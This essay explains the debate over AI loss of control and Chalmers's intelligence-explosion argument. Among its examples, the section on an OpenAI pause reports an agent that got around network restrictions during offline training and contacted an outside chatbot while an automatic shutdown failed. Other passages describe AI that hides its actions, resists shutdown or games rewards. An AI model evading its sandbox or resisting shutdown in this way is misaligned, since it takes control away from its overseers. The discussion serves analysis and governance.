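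Other definitions do not require loss of control to be irreversible. The code of practice for general-purpose models under the European Union's AI Act, which Barrett and colleagues also quote, defines it as humans losing the ability to "reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model", even briefly. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Q&A* (2026) describes models that exceed their authorised limits so far that an operator can no longer prevent or constrain the results. The institute's *AI Loss of Control Risk* grades loss of control by level, and corrective measures stop working only at level 5. The summary of a report in Apollo Research's *All Governances Papers* distinguishes deviation, bounded loss of control and strict loss of control. Apollo, which studies the risks of advanced AI, developed these three grades after finding that existing definitions had little in common. The claim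 that control of AI has already been lost may therefore be true under the European code and false under the Safety Report, even when people agree on the facts.

Chin and colleagues complain that all this literature discusses the loss of control without first defining control. They say people are in control when they can choose goals that are within reach but would not come about by themselves, and can then dependably achieve them. A goal is a state of the world that someone wants. This definition rules out travelling faster than light, which nobody can plausibly do; winning the lottery, which a person might do but cannot count on; and the sun rising, which would happen anyway.

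On this account, a person or group must meet four conditions to be in control, and the thermostat illustrates each of them. They must be able to set and change goals, as the householder does when she turns the dial. They need a working loop of sensing, deciding and intervening, which here means a thermometer, a switch and a heater. The loop must have enough capacity to cope with disturbances, which a small heater will lack on a very cold night. Chin and colleagues call this "requisite variety", a term from cybernetics, the study of control and communication in machines and living things. Finally, the parts of the system must not work against each other, as they do when a lodger keeps opening the window.

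This shifts attention from control over machines to control over what people care about. Chin and colleagues remark that a farmer with a great harvest who cannot cook will stay hungry. Mastery over AI would likewise be of little use to people who could no longer get what they needed. People can therefore lose control without any AI gaining it. For example, courts overwhelmed by AI-generated fake evidence can no longer work reliably, even though no machine has replaced the judges. Conversely, humanity might keep hold of the things it values without directly controlling AI systems. On their account, control is also relative to who has it and at what level. A company can lose control of one product while its board keeps control of the company.

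This definition is so broad that very ordinary failures satisfy it. One of the examples is an airline chatbot that offered discounts against company policy, and Chin and colleagues acknowledge that losses of control in their sense have been possible for a long time. Such losses can't mark a turning point in history. To describe anything like a singularity, the definition would also have to require irreversibility for humanity as a whole, meaning that humanity would lose the ability to set its goals again after getting them wrong.

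Chin and colleagues note that some writers reject talk of losing control because, they argue, people never had it. That is a reasonable reply to the wiki definition, which is about technological growth. It is much less convincing for AI systems, which their developers can currently retrain, restrict and switch off.

### Active and passive loss

In active loss of control, an AI system behaves in ways that undermine human control, for example by hiding what it does or resisting shutdown. In passive loss, people come to rely so heavily on AI for decisions and other important functions that they no longer exercise any real oversight. Bengio and colleagues analyse only active loss. They think it requires a system with the necessary abilities, a tendency to use them in harmful ways, and a deployment that gives it the opportunity. Experts disagree widely about how likely this is. Some think human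 extinction is plausible, while others expect that AI will never have the necessary abilities or that monitoring will catch dangerous behaviour in time.

Passive loss of control does not require an AI system to have harmful tendencies, and could happen even with a perfectly obedient one. Bengio and colleagues discuss related problems under the heading of human autonomy, citing a clinical study in which doctors' ability to detect tumours unaided was about 6% lower three months after AI support was introduced. In an experiment with 2,784 participants, people were less likely to correct an AI's mistaken suggestions when doing so took extra effort. These findings fall far short of a loss of control over society, but they show how control could become hard to regain even if no AI system resists human control, because the people who would have to take over are out of practice. Writers on "gradual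 disempowerment" extend this idea to whole economies and states.

Barrett and colleagues treat whether a loss of control is active or passive as separate from whether it is sudden or gradual, and from whether it is accidental or deliberate. An active loss could be gradual and deliberate, since a system might undermine its overseers over years with a person's deliberate help. They also separate the view that losing control is a harm in itself from the more common view that it is a hazard, a state of affairs from which harm may follow. A benevolent AI that nobody could correct would be dangerous on the more common view but might never do any damage, whereas on the first view people would already have lost something.

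### What anyone could foresee about a superior mind

Unpredictability, which the Safety Report leaves out of its definition, is central to Vinge's idea of the singularity. Yudkowsky gives the claim a strong form, in which the future after smarter-than-human intelligence is "absolutely unpredictable". His comparison with the chess computer Deep Blue supports only part of this claim. A beginner playing Deep Blue can't predict its next move, but anyone watching can predict that it will win because they know its goal and how well it plays.

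So a gap in intelligence makes a machine's methods harder to predict than the outcome. If people knew a superintelligence's aims, they could predict much of the result without following its reasoning, much as a patient can expect to wake up from an operation she couldn't perform. If they didn't know its aims, they would have trouble predicting even a machine no cleverer than themselves. The strong claim therefore assumes that people would know little about the machine's aims. Vinge's comparison of human beings with animals doesn't support that assumption, because animals have no part in designing people, whereas people could help design a superintelligence.

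In *Satori Before Singularity*, Murray Shanahan (2012), an AI researcher at Imperial College London, gives a more radical reason for doubt. He starts from Ludwig Wittgenstein's remark that if a lion could talk, people would not understand it, because understanding depends on sharing a way of life. If a human-level AI designed an AI superior to itself, the new AI should be even harder to understand. On this view, people might not even have the concepts to describe what it wanted. Shanahan observes that films and novels nearly always portray AI as either benevolent or psychopathic, and that both are stereotypes based on the values of modern Western society.

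Shanahan argues that human beings can hardly help thinking of the self as separate from the world, and that this habit causes both their fear of extinction and some of their most stubborn philosophical puzzles. A digital mind need not share it. He imagines a society of AIs that regularly split into copies and merge again, with calm periods in between long enough for connected thought. Such beings would have little use for the idea of a lasting self, and there would be no reason to expect them to reproduce or improve themselves. The intelligence explosion might then stop at AI+, the stage just beyond human intelligence, because no one would care to continue it. In Chalmers's terms this would be a defeater, something that keeps intelligent systems from using their capacity to create more intelligent ones. Shanahan grants that the explosion could also finish before any machine reached this state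 of mind.

Shanahan doesn't really side with Vinge's strong claim, because he reasons about what any mind capable of investigating the world would have to be like. For example, such a mind must distinguish how things seem from how they are. He even argues that the path he describes may be the only one through the space of possible minds. That is a bold proposal, since the essay ends by doubting whether people have the concepts to understand the alternatives. He says he is not making empirical predictions, and the essay works best as a counterexample to the view that a superintelligence must turn out either kind or murderous.

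If the future really were absolutely unpredictable, all confident forecasts of it would be unfounded, whether optimistic or pessimistic. Mills (2026), in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, reports Elon Musk's long-held view that superintelligence will leave the human race "like pet Labradors", which is a fairly detailed prediction about what minds beyond human understanding will choose to do with people. According to Common Dreams, the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton has put the chance that AI wipes out humanity at 10 to 20%. If the future were absolutely unpredictable, there could be no reason to prefer that figure to 1% or 90%. Chalmers avoids this problem because he lists extinction and the end of disease only as possibilities.

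The forecasters can avoid this problem by giving up the strong claim. They can say that nobody will be able to predict a superintelligence in detail, but that people can still foresee the broad outcome from what they know about its aims and abilities. This position is sensible, but they must then argue for the outcome and can no longer cite the event horizon as support.

The strong claim still allows one prediction, Vinge's own, that the runaway would be "beyond any hope of control". If people could foresee nothing about what a superintelligence would do, they could not count on it to do what they asked, and so they would not be in control. But we can't infer from this whether the result would be good or bad for them.

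### Good's condition

In his famous paragraph of 1965, I. J. Good separates the intelligence explosion from the question of control. He writes that the first ultraintelligent machine will be the last necessary invention, provided that it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". Chalmers puts a full stop before this condition when he quotes the sentence, and readers who know the paragraph from quotations may miss it. Good adds that people seldom make this point outside science fiction, which he says is sometimes worth taking seriously.

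A Gizmodo article observes that quotations almost always leave out Good's condition, along with the monograph's opening sentence, in which he says that human survival depends on building an ultraintelligent machine early. The shortened sentence Chalmers quotes makes Good's promise unconditional, but Chalmers isn't hiding anything, because he goes on to ask at length how people might bring about a good outcome.

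Good's condition that the machine be docile applies only to his claim that people can stop inventing once it exists. He thinks the intelligence explosion will "unquestionably" follow from the first ultraintelligent machine, docile or not. If the machine is not docile, people will need at least one more invention, a way to control it, and they will have to devise it without the machine's help.

Good's condition is somewhat circular. A machine that will truthfully explain how to keep it under control is already largely under control, so the condition describes the desired outcome but not how to reach it. His earlier papers each make a different suggestion. In 1959 he wrote that the important thing would be to give the machines the aim of serving human beings. In 1962 he wanted there to be, sooner or later, only one such machine, under the control of the United Nations, because several might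 come into conflict. The first suggestion concerns the machine's aims and the second concerns who controls it. These are different problems, since a docile machine could still have the wrong owner.

### The singularity and loss of control as separate questions

Good's paragraph allows for an intelligence explosion that people control and one that they don't. People can also keep or lose control without an explosion, so there are four possibilities. In the table, "singularity" means an intelligence explosion, which is Chalmers's moderate sense, and "loss of control" has the Safety Report's sense.

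| | People keep control | People lose control |
|---|---|---|
| **Singularity** | Good's docile machine: it designs ever better successors and tells people how to control them | Vinge's runaway: superhuman minds drive progress and nobody can stop or steer them |
| **No singularity** | Vinge's "golden age": very powerful machines, but nobody manages to automate their design | A powerful but unintelligent system seizes resources, or societies come to depend on ordinary AI that they can no longer do without |

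People most often overlook the bottom right-hand cell. Shanahan mentions the danger of an out-of-control AI that is "superhumanly-powerful, but cognitively unsophisticated" and aggressively acquires resources. He imagines a stupid system that releases self-replicating microscopic machines to turn everything they touch into paperclips. It could do this without ever designing a better version of itself. Passive loss belongs in the same cell, because people could grow dependent on AI that was no more capable than today's.

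Whether the top left-hand cell is empty depends on the definition of "singularity". It is empty under the wiki definition and under Thorstad's full statement, in which artificial agents end up in firm control of human destiny. Under either definition, Good's docile machine would not count as a singularity, however far its successors surpassed human intelligence. These definitions are a poor choice because whether an intelligence explosion would escape human control is one of the most important questions about it, and they settle it before anyone has looked at the evidence.

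### The pause at OpenAI

In September 2026 OpenAI lost part of its control over an AI system for a few hours. According to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Pauses Training, Tool-Use Of Top AI Models*, an agent got around its network restrictions on 20 September, during a training exercise meant to run offline, and asked an outside chatbot for help with its task. In its safety case, the written argument that the work was safe, OpenAI had assumed the model could not reach the live internet. An automatic switch that should have stopped the run did not trigger, and staff shut it down by hand two and a half hours after the alert. The company then paused training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models.

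The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель* ("OpenAI has introduced the Control Room system, which stops an AI model in 35 seconds") reports that training resumed on 1 October, with the models cut off from the internet, after the company's second pause in three months. OpenAI has since added a central system that must give permission before a model produces any output. If that system breaks down, every request fails until it is working again.

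This was not a loss of control under the Safety Report's definition, because people regained control within hours and the sacrifice this required was unwelcome but not extreme. It was a partial loss under the European code's wording, because OpenAI could not reliably direct the model that day but could still shut it down. Chin and colleagues' account is more informative because it shows where the failure lay. The sensing part of the loop worked, since the monitoring raised an alert, but the automatic intervention failed and people intervened instead. OpenAI lost control of a single training run but kept control of its research programme, which it was able to halt altogether.

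The incident also separates the three claims in the usual definition. The model's actions were unforeseen, at least in the safety case, and for a time uncontrolled, but they were not irreversible in any way that mattered. Like the thermostat, the new permission system doesn't require anyone to predict what will happen next. It only requires that the model be unable to continue without approval. How well such a system would hold against a far more capable model is unclear, since the September agent defeated a safeguard that OpenAI had also believed to be sufficient.

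### Is control that people give away also lost?

In November 2026 AI leaders argued publicly over a voluntary loss of control. On 25 November Mills reported for Axios, citing unnamed people familiar with discussions inside Anthropic, that some of the company's employees agreed that humanity will, and in many cases should, safely hand authority to superintelligent systems rather than fight to keep it. The argument is that if statistics show self-driving cars are safer than human drivers, people should drive much less. Similarly, once AI can cure diseases or prevent disasters better than any person, refusing to let it decide becomes irrational or even unethical. Mills cited a February interview in which Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said of "life-critical, safety-critical cases" that "we really want to turn it over" to AI. He has also said that in many cases people will want to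 stay in charge even if they decide less well.

Wang had written three days earlier that people should not accept a "handover" of society to AI. The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to 'surrender' free will to AI* reports that Sam Altman of OpenAI said that if curing cancer meant losing "all agency and control and voice in the future", it was "a terrible sales pitch". Amodei called it absurd to suggest he wanted people to surrender their free will. In his reply, reprinted in NDTV Profit's *Dario Amodei Calls 'Human Free Will' Claims About AI 'Absurd'*, he wrote that advocates of autocracy have always promised better and faster decisions, and that society should not give up legitimacy or self-determination for efficiency even if the promise were true. He said the same argument "applies word for word against governance by AI". He accused his critics of confusing AI that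 runs the world with AI that drives a car or designs a cancer drug.

None of the executives defended handing over government, so the two sides were closer than the headlines suggested. They still disagreed about which decisions count as mere tasks. Chin and colleagues' idea of levels gives Amodei's distinction some substance. A passenger in a self-driving car gives up steering but still chooses the destination, so she keeps control at the level she cares about, and if she could not drive before, she has gained some. But enough delegated tasks may add up to something more than tasks. Castro (2026), in *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*, writes that the industry finds it increasingly hard to separate machines that govern people from machines that do more of people's work and decision-making.

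AI research is a difficult case because designing the next model is a specific task, like designing a drug, but it is also the step on which Good's intelligence explosion depends. Amodei acknowledged in the same exchange that "we may want limits" on recursive self-improvement. He did not expect it to be safe for Claude, Anthropic's model, to build successive frontier models entirely by itself, but The Straits Times notes that he did not say what the limits should be.

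Control that people give away can also be lost under the Safety Report's definition, which covers the resulting state however it came about. Someone who sells a house has not been wronged, as someone whose house is seized by squatters has, but neither can decide any longer who lives there. Bengio and colleagues include people who believe that less human control over AI would be desirable among those who might undermine it on purpose. Under their definition, a handover that people could cancel at any time would not be a loss of control, but one that they could not cancel would be, even if everyone had agreed to it. People must be able to cancel it in practice as well as in law. For example, a legal right to overrule a diagnostic system gives doctors little control once they can no longer read the scans.

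People who handed a society's decisions to AI would be giving up other people's control as well as their own. InfoCom reports that Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, think society should decide how far AI should be allowed to exceed human intelligence. A vote would settle who has the right to decide. Minorities can accept majority decisions partly because they may win the next election. But no later vote could undo an irreversible handover, so people who had opposed it, or who were not yet born, would have lost control without ever agreeing to give it up.

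## The argument that machines would improve themselves past human intelligence

Good gave his reasons for expecting an intelligence explosion in two sentences. In 2010 Chalmers spread the same reasoning over numbered premises, so that anyone who rejects the conclusion has to say which premise is false. He uses three levels of ability. *AI* is artificial intelligence at least equal to an average human, *AI+* surpasses the most intelligent human, and *AI++* is superintelligence. In outline, the argument runs:

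1. Equivalence: people will create AI before long.
2. Extension: once there is AI, there will soon be AI+.
3. Amplification: once there is AI+, there will soon be AI++.
4. So there will be AI++ before too long.

Chalmers uses "before long" to mean within centuries and "soon" to mean within decades. In 2010 he said he would be surprised to see human-level AI before 2040, though he thought it more likely than not by 2100. Every line of the argument also includes the condition "absent defeaters". A defeater is something that keeps intelligent systems from using an ability they already have, such as a nuclear war or a decision not to build AI. The condition is therefore narrower than "unless something prevents it", which would make the conclusion trivial. If people lacked the ability to build AI, that would make the first premise false rather than count as a defeater.

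### Equivalence: machines as intelligent as people

Chalmers supports the first premise mainly with an argument from brain emulation. He argues that the brain is a machine, in the sense that its parts interact according to laws, and that people will in time be able to simulate those parts closely enough to reproduce roughly how a person behaves. On his view, such a simulation would be AI.

The philosopher J. R. Lucas argued in 1961 that no machine could equal a human mind. He relied on Gödel's theorem that any consistent formal system strong enough for arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable. Lucas thought a human being can see that such a statement is true. The physicist Roger Penrose holds that the brain uses quantum processes that no algorithm can reproduce, and the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus held that human thinking is not a matter of applying rules to symbols. Chalmers believes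 that all these arguments fail, but he doesn't need to show it, because none of his premises requires AI to be an ordinary computer. If a special quantum process makes people intelligent, engineers could build a device that uses it too.

John Searle accepted that people might emulate a brain but denied that the emulation would therefore have a mind. Chalmers replies by measuring intelligence through behaviour alone, because a system that produces superintelligent answers will transform the world whether or not it understands them. The argument still works as a forecast of what machines will do, though it leaves open whether they would be conscious. Chalmers takes most seriously the objection that something nonphysical affects how the brain works and that nobody could emulate it. He sees little evidence for this but does not regard the matter as settled.

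In 2012 the *Journal of Consciousness Studies* published 26 commentaries on the paper, and Awret's *Introduction* (2012) matched many of them to the premises they dispute. The neuroscientist Susan Greenfield and the cyberneticist Francis Heylighen attacked the emulation argument. Greenfield doubted that the brain is computational, and Heylighen held that the brain cannot be separated from its surroundings. Chalmers replied that engineers could put an AI in a robot body or simulate its surroundings along with it. That would take more computing power but no new principle.

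The philosopher Selmer Bringsjord offered a more technical version of Lucas's objection. He argued that human minds can do things that no Turing machine (the standard mathematical model of a computer) can do, and that a system at the level of a Turing machine can never create one above it. Chalmers points out that intelligence varies enormously among systems at the same computational level. If mice and Einstein are both at the level of a Turing machine, an AI could far surpass Einstein without rising above that level.

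Chalmers also argued from evolution that if a blind process produced human intelligence, people who can plan ahead should be able to produce it faster. Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom pointed out that only a planet where intelligence evolved has anyone on it to ask how easily it evolves, so its appearance on Earth is weak evidence that it evolves easily. They thought separate lines of evolution, such as the one that led to the octopus, offered better evidence. Chalmers accepted that the argument from evolution should come second to the argument from emulation.

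The AI of 2026 came from machine learning, which Chalmers had listed as a possibility besides these two routes. Jakub Pachocki, chief scientist of OpenAI, describes the main step as pretraining, in which a model learns to predict text from a very large amount of data. Developers then use further training to draw out particular abilities. OpenAI had been giving its models unsolved mathematical problems for more than a year when, after an upgrade, they began to produce one groundbreaking result after another, including answers to questions its staff had long thought about.

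This settles the first premise, at least for mathematics. One can still believe, with Lucas, that some truths are beyond any machine, but this belief is no longer a reason to expect machines to do worse than mathematicians in practice. The same systems still fail at some things that most people find easy, so whether the premise is true as Chalmers words it depends on how one weighs different tasks.

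### Extension: from human level to beyond it

The second premise depends on what Chalmers calls an extendible method, one that people can easily improve to produce more intelligent systems. If AI comes from such a method, AI+ follows almost by definition.

Some methods of creating human-level intelligence are not extendible, meaning that improving the method does not produce greater intelligence. Human reproduction is one example, since parents cannot have more intelligent children by getting better at reproducing. Brain emulation has a similar problem, because a more accurate copy of a brain is not a more intelligent one. It would have to help indirectly, for instance if emulated researchers on fast computers found a better method. Chalmers thinks that programming, machine learning and artificial evolution are all likely to be extendible. A critic could reply that humans are already at or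 near the peak of possible intelligence, or that human engineers can create minds up to the human level and no further, but either would be quite a coincidence.

Drew McDermott, an AI researcher, doubted that any of the three methods could be extended far enough, and argued that hardware breakthroughs come in unpredictable jumps, so nobody can count on the next one. Chalmers replied that this premise requires only a small extension, from the human level to just above it. Igor Aleksander, another AI researcher, thought people would need complete knowledge of their own minds before they could design a system more intelligent than themselves. Chalmers answered that machine learning might produce such a system without that knowledge.

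Chalmers was right on this point. Pachocki calls modern training a simple process that is hard to interpret, and says that nobody could predict which abilities would appear at which stage. The method has also proved extendible. OpenAI tracks its progress by log-perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts the next word or piece of a word, here in the company's own code. GPT-3.5, the basis of the original ChatGPT, scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, and the mathematical results began with a model that scored about 0.76. If these are natural logarithms, as is usual, GPT-3.5's average uncertainty was equivalent to a choice among 2.7 equally likely options, and the later model's to a choice among 2.1.

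The models kept improving after they could converse as fluently as people, and after they could do mathematics as well as experts. Progress has also been less orderly than in Chalmers's premises, where AI arrives first and AI+ later. Machines surpassed experts in some fields before they caught up with ordinary people in others.

### Amplification and the proportionality thesis

The third premise describes the intelligence explosion. Let AI₁ be the first AI+, AI₀ its creator, and δ the difference in intelligence between them. AI₁ then creates AI₂, which is more intelligent than AI₁ by at least δ. AI₂ creates AI₃ in the same way, and so on. If the sequence continues long enough, it reaches superintelligence.

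Self-improvement continues only if a gain in intelligence always brings at least a proportionate gain in the ability to design intelligent systems, which Chalmers calls the *proportionality thesis*. This is a stronger claim than Good's remark that a better designer will design better machines, which could be true even if the gains shrank.

The table shows three families of machines, each starting with a machine 10% more intelligent than people, with the human level set at 1. In one family, each generation is 10% more intelligent than the one before. In another, each generation adds a tenth of the human level. In the third, the percentage gain halves each time, from 10% to 5% to 2.5%, which is Chalmers's example of diminishing returns.

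| Generation | 10% more each time | Same amount each time | Gains that halve |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.10 | 1.10 | 1.10 |
| 2 | 1.21 | 1.20 | 1.16 |
| 3 | 1.33 | 1.30 | 1.18 |
| 10 | 2.59 | 2.00 | 1.21 |
| 49 | 107 | 5.90 | 1.21 |

If each generation of machines is 10% more intelligent than the last, the 49th generation passes a hundred times the human level. If each generation instead adds a fixed tenth of the human level, reaching that point takes 990 generations, which is why Chalmers suggests treating δ as a ratio. If the gain starts at 10% and halves with each generation, intelligence levels off at about 21% above the human level.

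Diminishing returns can also prevent an explosion without imposing a ceiling. If the gains shrank more slowly, to a half, a third, a quarter and so on of the first 10%, intelligence would grow without limit, but it would take about 6 × 10¹⁹ generations to increase a hundredfold. Someone arguing for an explosion therefore has to show both that minds far above the human level are possible and that the gains would stay large for long enough to reach them. With a steady gain of 10% per generation, a hundredfold increase would take 49 generations.

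McDermott objected that a series of ever smaller increases in intelligence reaches a limit. Chalmers replied that his definitions rule this out, because each increase must be at least a fixed minimum, δ. He is right about the logic, but this doesn't settle the disagreement, because McDermott can deny that there will always be a next machine that meets the definition.

Chalmers gives a positive argument for the thesis. He says the difference in design ability between Alan Turing and an average person was fairly small, yet Turing designed a computer and the average person designs nothing of importance. He suggests that a 10% gain in intelligence might therefore lead to gains well above 10% in the next generation. The example shows that small differences between designers can make large differences in what they design. But Turing's computer was not a better designer than Turing, so we can infer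 little from the example about a chain in which each product has to design the next.

A teacher in an audience at Berkeley tested this reasoning by applying it to teaching. Suppose that people train a *superteacher*, who surpasses every existing teacher. Since teachers also teach teachers, a superteacher could train even better ones, and there would "unquestionably" be a teaching explosion. Hardly anyone would believe this. Chalmers suggests that a teacher who is 10% better need not produce pupils who are 10% better at teaching, and that the capacity of the human brain would bring diminishing returns. Machine designers can change the hardware, which teachers can't, so the two cases may well differ. But the parody has the same form as Good's argument, so that form alone can't establish his conclusion.

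Chalmers uses the term *structural obstacles* for the ways the third premise might fail. Returns might diminish, intelligence might have an upper limit close to the human level, or people might be unable to start the process. Designers might also get stuck on a local peak, from which every small change makes a system worse. He thinks this last problem is manageable, because a design can be varied in so many directions and an intelligent designer can jump to a promising design some distance away. He considers diminishing returns the most serious obstacle. In 2012 he said he was mildly disappointed that no commentator had concentrated on the proportionality thesis, since the success of his argument might largely depend on it. Thorstad later criticized the claim of growth that the thesis is meant to support.

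### The speed explosion

The timing depends on how long each generation takes. At two years each, 49 generations would last 98 years, which is hard to call "soon". Chalmers addresses this by assuming that AI+ would run on much faster hardware than the human brain. In Solomonoff's speed explosion, the first design cycle takes two years and each later one takes half as long as the one before, so all 49 generations fit inside four years.

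The figures soon become hard to believe. The twentieth cycle would last about two minutes, which would have to include building the new machine as well as designing it. Suppose that manufacturing and testing take three months of the first two-year cycle, and that faster thinking does not shorten them in later cycles. The 49 generations would then take nearly sixteen years, with more than twelve spent on manufacturing and testing. That is still within Chalmers's "decades", but after the first few cycles, faster thinking would barely reduce the total.

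The two explosions are logically independent, since machines could get faster without getting more intelligent, or the reverse. Chalmers can therefore fall back on speed if the proportionality thesis fails. He imagines a being that achieves in one second what the hundreds of scientists of the Manhattan Project achieved in five years. It could do this with ideas no better than theirs if it had enough copies of itself and ran about 158 million times faster. He suggests that such a being would be at least as far above people as people are above dogs.

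Marcus Hutter, an AI researcher who defended the speed explosion in one of the 2012 commentaries, asked whether anyone would notice it. If everything sped up equally, the people or machines inside the explosion would see no change. Chalmers replied that some processes would probably stay as slow as before, giving those inside something to compare with. Having to wait for these processes would also slow the designers down.

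### Doing without a single measure of intelligence

The argument assumes that intelligence is a quantity that both people and machines can have. The philosopher Massimo Pigliucci heard an early version as a talk and complained, in a post republished by the technology think tank IEET, that Chalmers refused to define AI, AI+ or AI++. The published paper defines all three, but in terms of intelligence, which it leaves undefined. Daniel Dennett objected that any measure of intelligence people devise will be centred on human beings and will distort what it measures. Chalmers answered that such a measure would at least capture something people care about.

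His fuller answer is that the argument does not need to refer to intelligence. It needs one capacity, G, that amplifies itself, and another, H, that people care about and that increases with G. For example, G might be programming ability and H might be some kind of scientific reasoning.

In the formal version, G(x) is a number that measures how much of the capacity system x has, and G′(x) is the highest value of G that x could give to a system it creates. G is *self-amplifying*, starting from people, if people can create a system with more of it than they have themselves, so that G′(people) > G(people), and if G′ keeps pace with G among the systems that follow. Keeping pace means that whenever G(a) > G(b),

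G′(a) / G′(b) ≥ G(a) / G(b).

This is the proportionality thesis in symbols. Let AI₀ be people and AI₁ the system they create, and let δ now stand for the ratio G(AI₁) / G(AI₀), which is greater than 1. The inequality says that AI₁'s best possible creation exceeds people's best possible creation by a factor of at least δ. People's best is at least as good as AI₁, since they did create it, so AI₁ can create an AI₂ with G(AI₂) ≥ δ × G(AI₁). Repeating the step gives

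G(AIₙ) ≥ δⁿ × G(AI₀),

which passes any level if n is large enough. For H the requirement is weaker. However high a level of H one names, there must be some level of G above which every system has at least that much H. If superhuman science needed a thousandfold increase in programming ability, for example, then at 10% a time it would arrive after 73 generations.

If each gain is half the previous one, the gains fail the test at the first step, because AI₁ has 10% more G than people, but the best system it can build is only 5% better than the best that people can build.

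Programming ability passes part of the test, because people can evidently create systems that program better than most programmers, and programming is part of making AI. It is much less clear whether G′ keeps pace with G. OpenAI reports that its models' predictions improved steeply in 2026 and attributes this mostly to long-term research and investment in computing, and in smaller part to automation. It adds that its newest models already contain "meaningful design contributions coming from AI", so there is some feedback loop. But a model that programs twice as well still needs computers for its experiments and ideas worth testing, and there is no obvious reason why its successor should be twice as good. One could instead choose "the ability to design AI" as G, but then the claim that G amplifies itself is just the proportionality thesis.

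Chalmers uses the term *correlation obstacles* for reasons that H might fail to rise with G. An explosion in programming ability would matter much less if nothing else improved with it. The evidence since 2010 is fairly encouraging for his argument, because OpenAI found that better prediction of text brought new abilities in fields as different as mathematics and cybersecurity. However, answers in both fields are relatively easy to check. Chalmers expected intelligence to correlate more with calculation than with wisdom. He also noted that G need not raise H directly, since a brilliant designer of AI may be no happier than anyone else and still be able to create happy systems.

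Replacing intelligence with G removes the need for a single quantity that covers every mental ability, but G still needs a meaningful scale because the inequality compares ratios. The machines whose gains halve with each generation level off at 1.21 on the original scale. If they are scored instead by 1 divided by their remaining distance from that ceiling, their scores roughly double with every generation, even though the machines and their order are unchanged. Chalmers concedes that rescaling can make his argument succeed or fail, and asks for a scale that fits people's intuitive sense of what would count as far beyond human.

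The proportionality thesis concerns how much better one system is than another, but existing benchmarks can reliably rank models without measuring the size of the difference. Log-perplexity, for example, has a floor above zero because nobody could predict text perfectly, and OpenAI does not know where that floor is. As models approach it, smaller improvements in the score will represent larger gains in ability. Similar problems affect scales that combine many benchmarks, such as Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index*. Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, built a comparable scale to estimate how fast quality-adjusted AI prices were falling. When Zhu left out benchmarks whose questions the models might have seen in training, the ranking of the models hardly changed (the correlation was 0.998), but the estimated price trend changed by 0.49 log points a year, against a headline figure of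 0.73.

### Obstacles that leave the ability intact

Even if people and machines could produce an intelligence explosion, they might not do so. Chalmers calls the possible reasons *manifestation obstacles* and thinks they are more serious than structural obstacles. Some are circumstantial, such as a global war or a shortage of energy or money. He notes that most feedback loops in nature stop because they run out of resources, but he expects there to be enough energy for many generations of AI+.

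Resource limits also show that Chalmers's argument depends on what counts as a "defeater". If a laboratory can't afford the computers for its next model, one could say either that it has the capacity to build the model but lack of money is a defeater, or that it lacks the capacity. The first description leaves the argument intact, but under the second its third premise may be false. Chalmers admits in a footnote that the line is blurry and says that this doesn't matter much for his purposes. It matters more for predicting what will happen, because if defeaters are common, a conclusion that holds only "absent defeaters" can't serve as a forecast.

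The other manifestation obstacles are motivational, and Chalmers considers these the most likely of all. People might stop wanting to build AI+, or governments might forbid it. AI+ systems might also decline to create successors, because their designers made them that way or because they saw no advantage in it. Chalmers agrees that a single AI+ determined to create more intelligent ones would be enough, but only if it comes first, since otherwise other AI+ systems might hold it back.

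Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher, proposed an "AI Nanny", a mildly superhuman system with powers of surveillance that would hold back other machines and delay the singularity until people understood it better. Chalmers objected that a nanny would be harder to build than an ordinary AI of the same ability, so a more capable AI would already exist by the time the nanny was ready. A single project that broke away early could defeat the plan.

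### Agreed limits: OpenAI and Anthropic, November and December 2026

Late in 2026 two leading AI companies began to discuss prevention of roughly this kind, with people rather than a machine in charge. On 22 November Pachocki published OpenAI's record of log-perplexity and proposed that developers agree on common limits based on this and other measurements. They would not cross a limit until they had reached a definite milestone in understanding and monitoring their models. Pachocki expected further transformative abilities to appear at a log-perplexity between 0.70 and 0.68 but did not say where the first limit should be.

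Eight days later Altman and Brockman took up the idea in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, which argues for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. According to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026), they would let the limits rise over time. They argued that limits were needed because people could lose control of even a perfectly aligned system, one with the goals people intended it to have. Altman called the proposal "a high-level idea" whose details would matter a lot.

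Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). Kaplan published the company's own curve and agreed that developers must avoid recursive self-improvement without human oversight. But Kaplan doubted that pretraining loss (the same measure as log-perplexity) could serve as the limit, because it does not account for reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models learn from rewards to solve problems and write code.

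The figures in IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* ("Anthropic responds to OpenAI's 'AI speed limit' proposal") show the difficulty of limiting models by their loss. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 had almost the same loss, about 0.904, but scored 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's version of the Epoch index. o3 scored 149 with a loss of 0.902, while GPT-4.5 scored 137 with a loss of 0.876. A limit at 0.88 would therefore have blocked GPT-4.5 but allowed o3. Kaplan also warned that developers could game the measure, and that a cap on pretraining would push them towards more reinforcement learning, where badly designed rewards can teach a model to pursue a high score for its own sake.

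Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, studied models whose parameters anyone can download. Among those with the same perplexity, ability rose about half as fast as at the open-weight frontier, with a likely range of 35% to 75%. Ivanov thinks it far from certain that the same holds for the leading companies' models, but if it does, a cap on perplexity could at most halve the speed of progress. It might still work better than a cap on computing power. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, quotes a member of the evaluation group METR who prefers perplexity to computing power because much of the recent acceleration comes from using the same computers more efficiently.

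The companies are arguing about which capacity to limit. An intelligence explosion needs a capacity that amplifies itself, which Chalmers calls G, and predicting text is at most one part of it. Kaplan's alternatives come closer to addressing G. According to IT之家, they include tracking how much AI speeds up AI research, stationing outside auditors in the laboratories, and waiting a while before using a new model to develop its successor.

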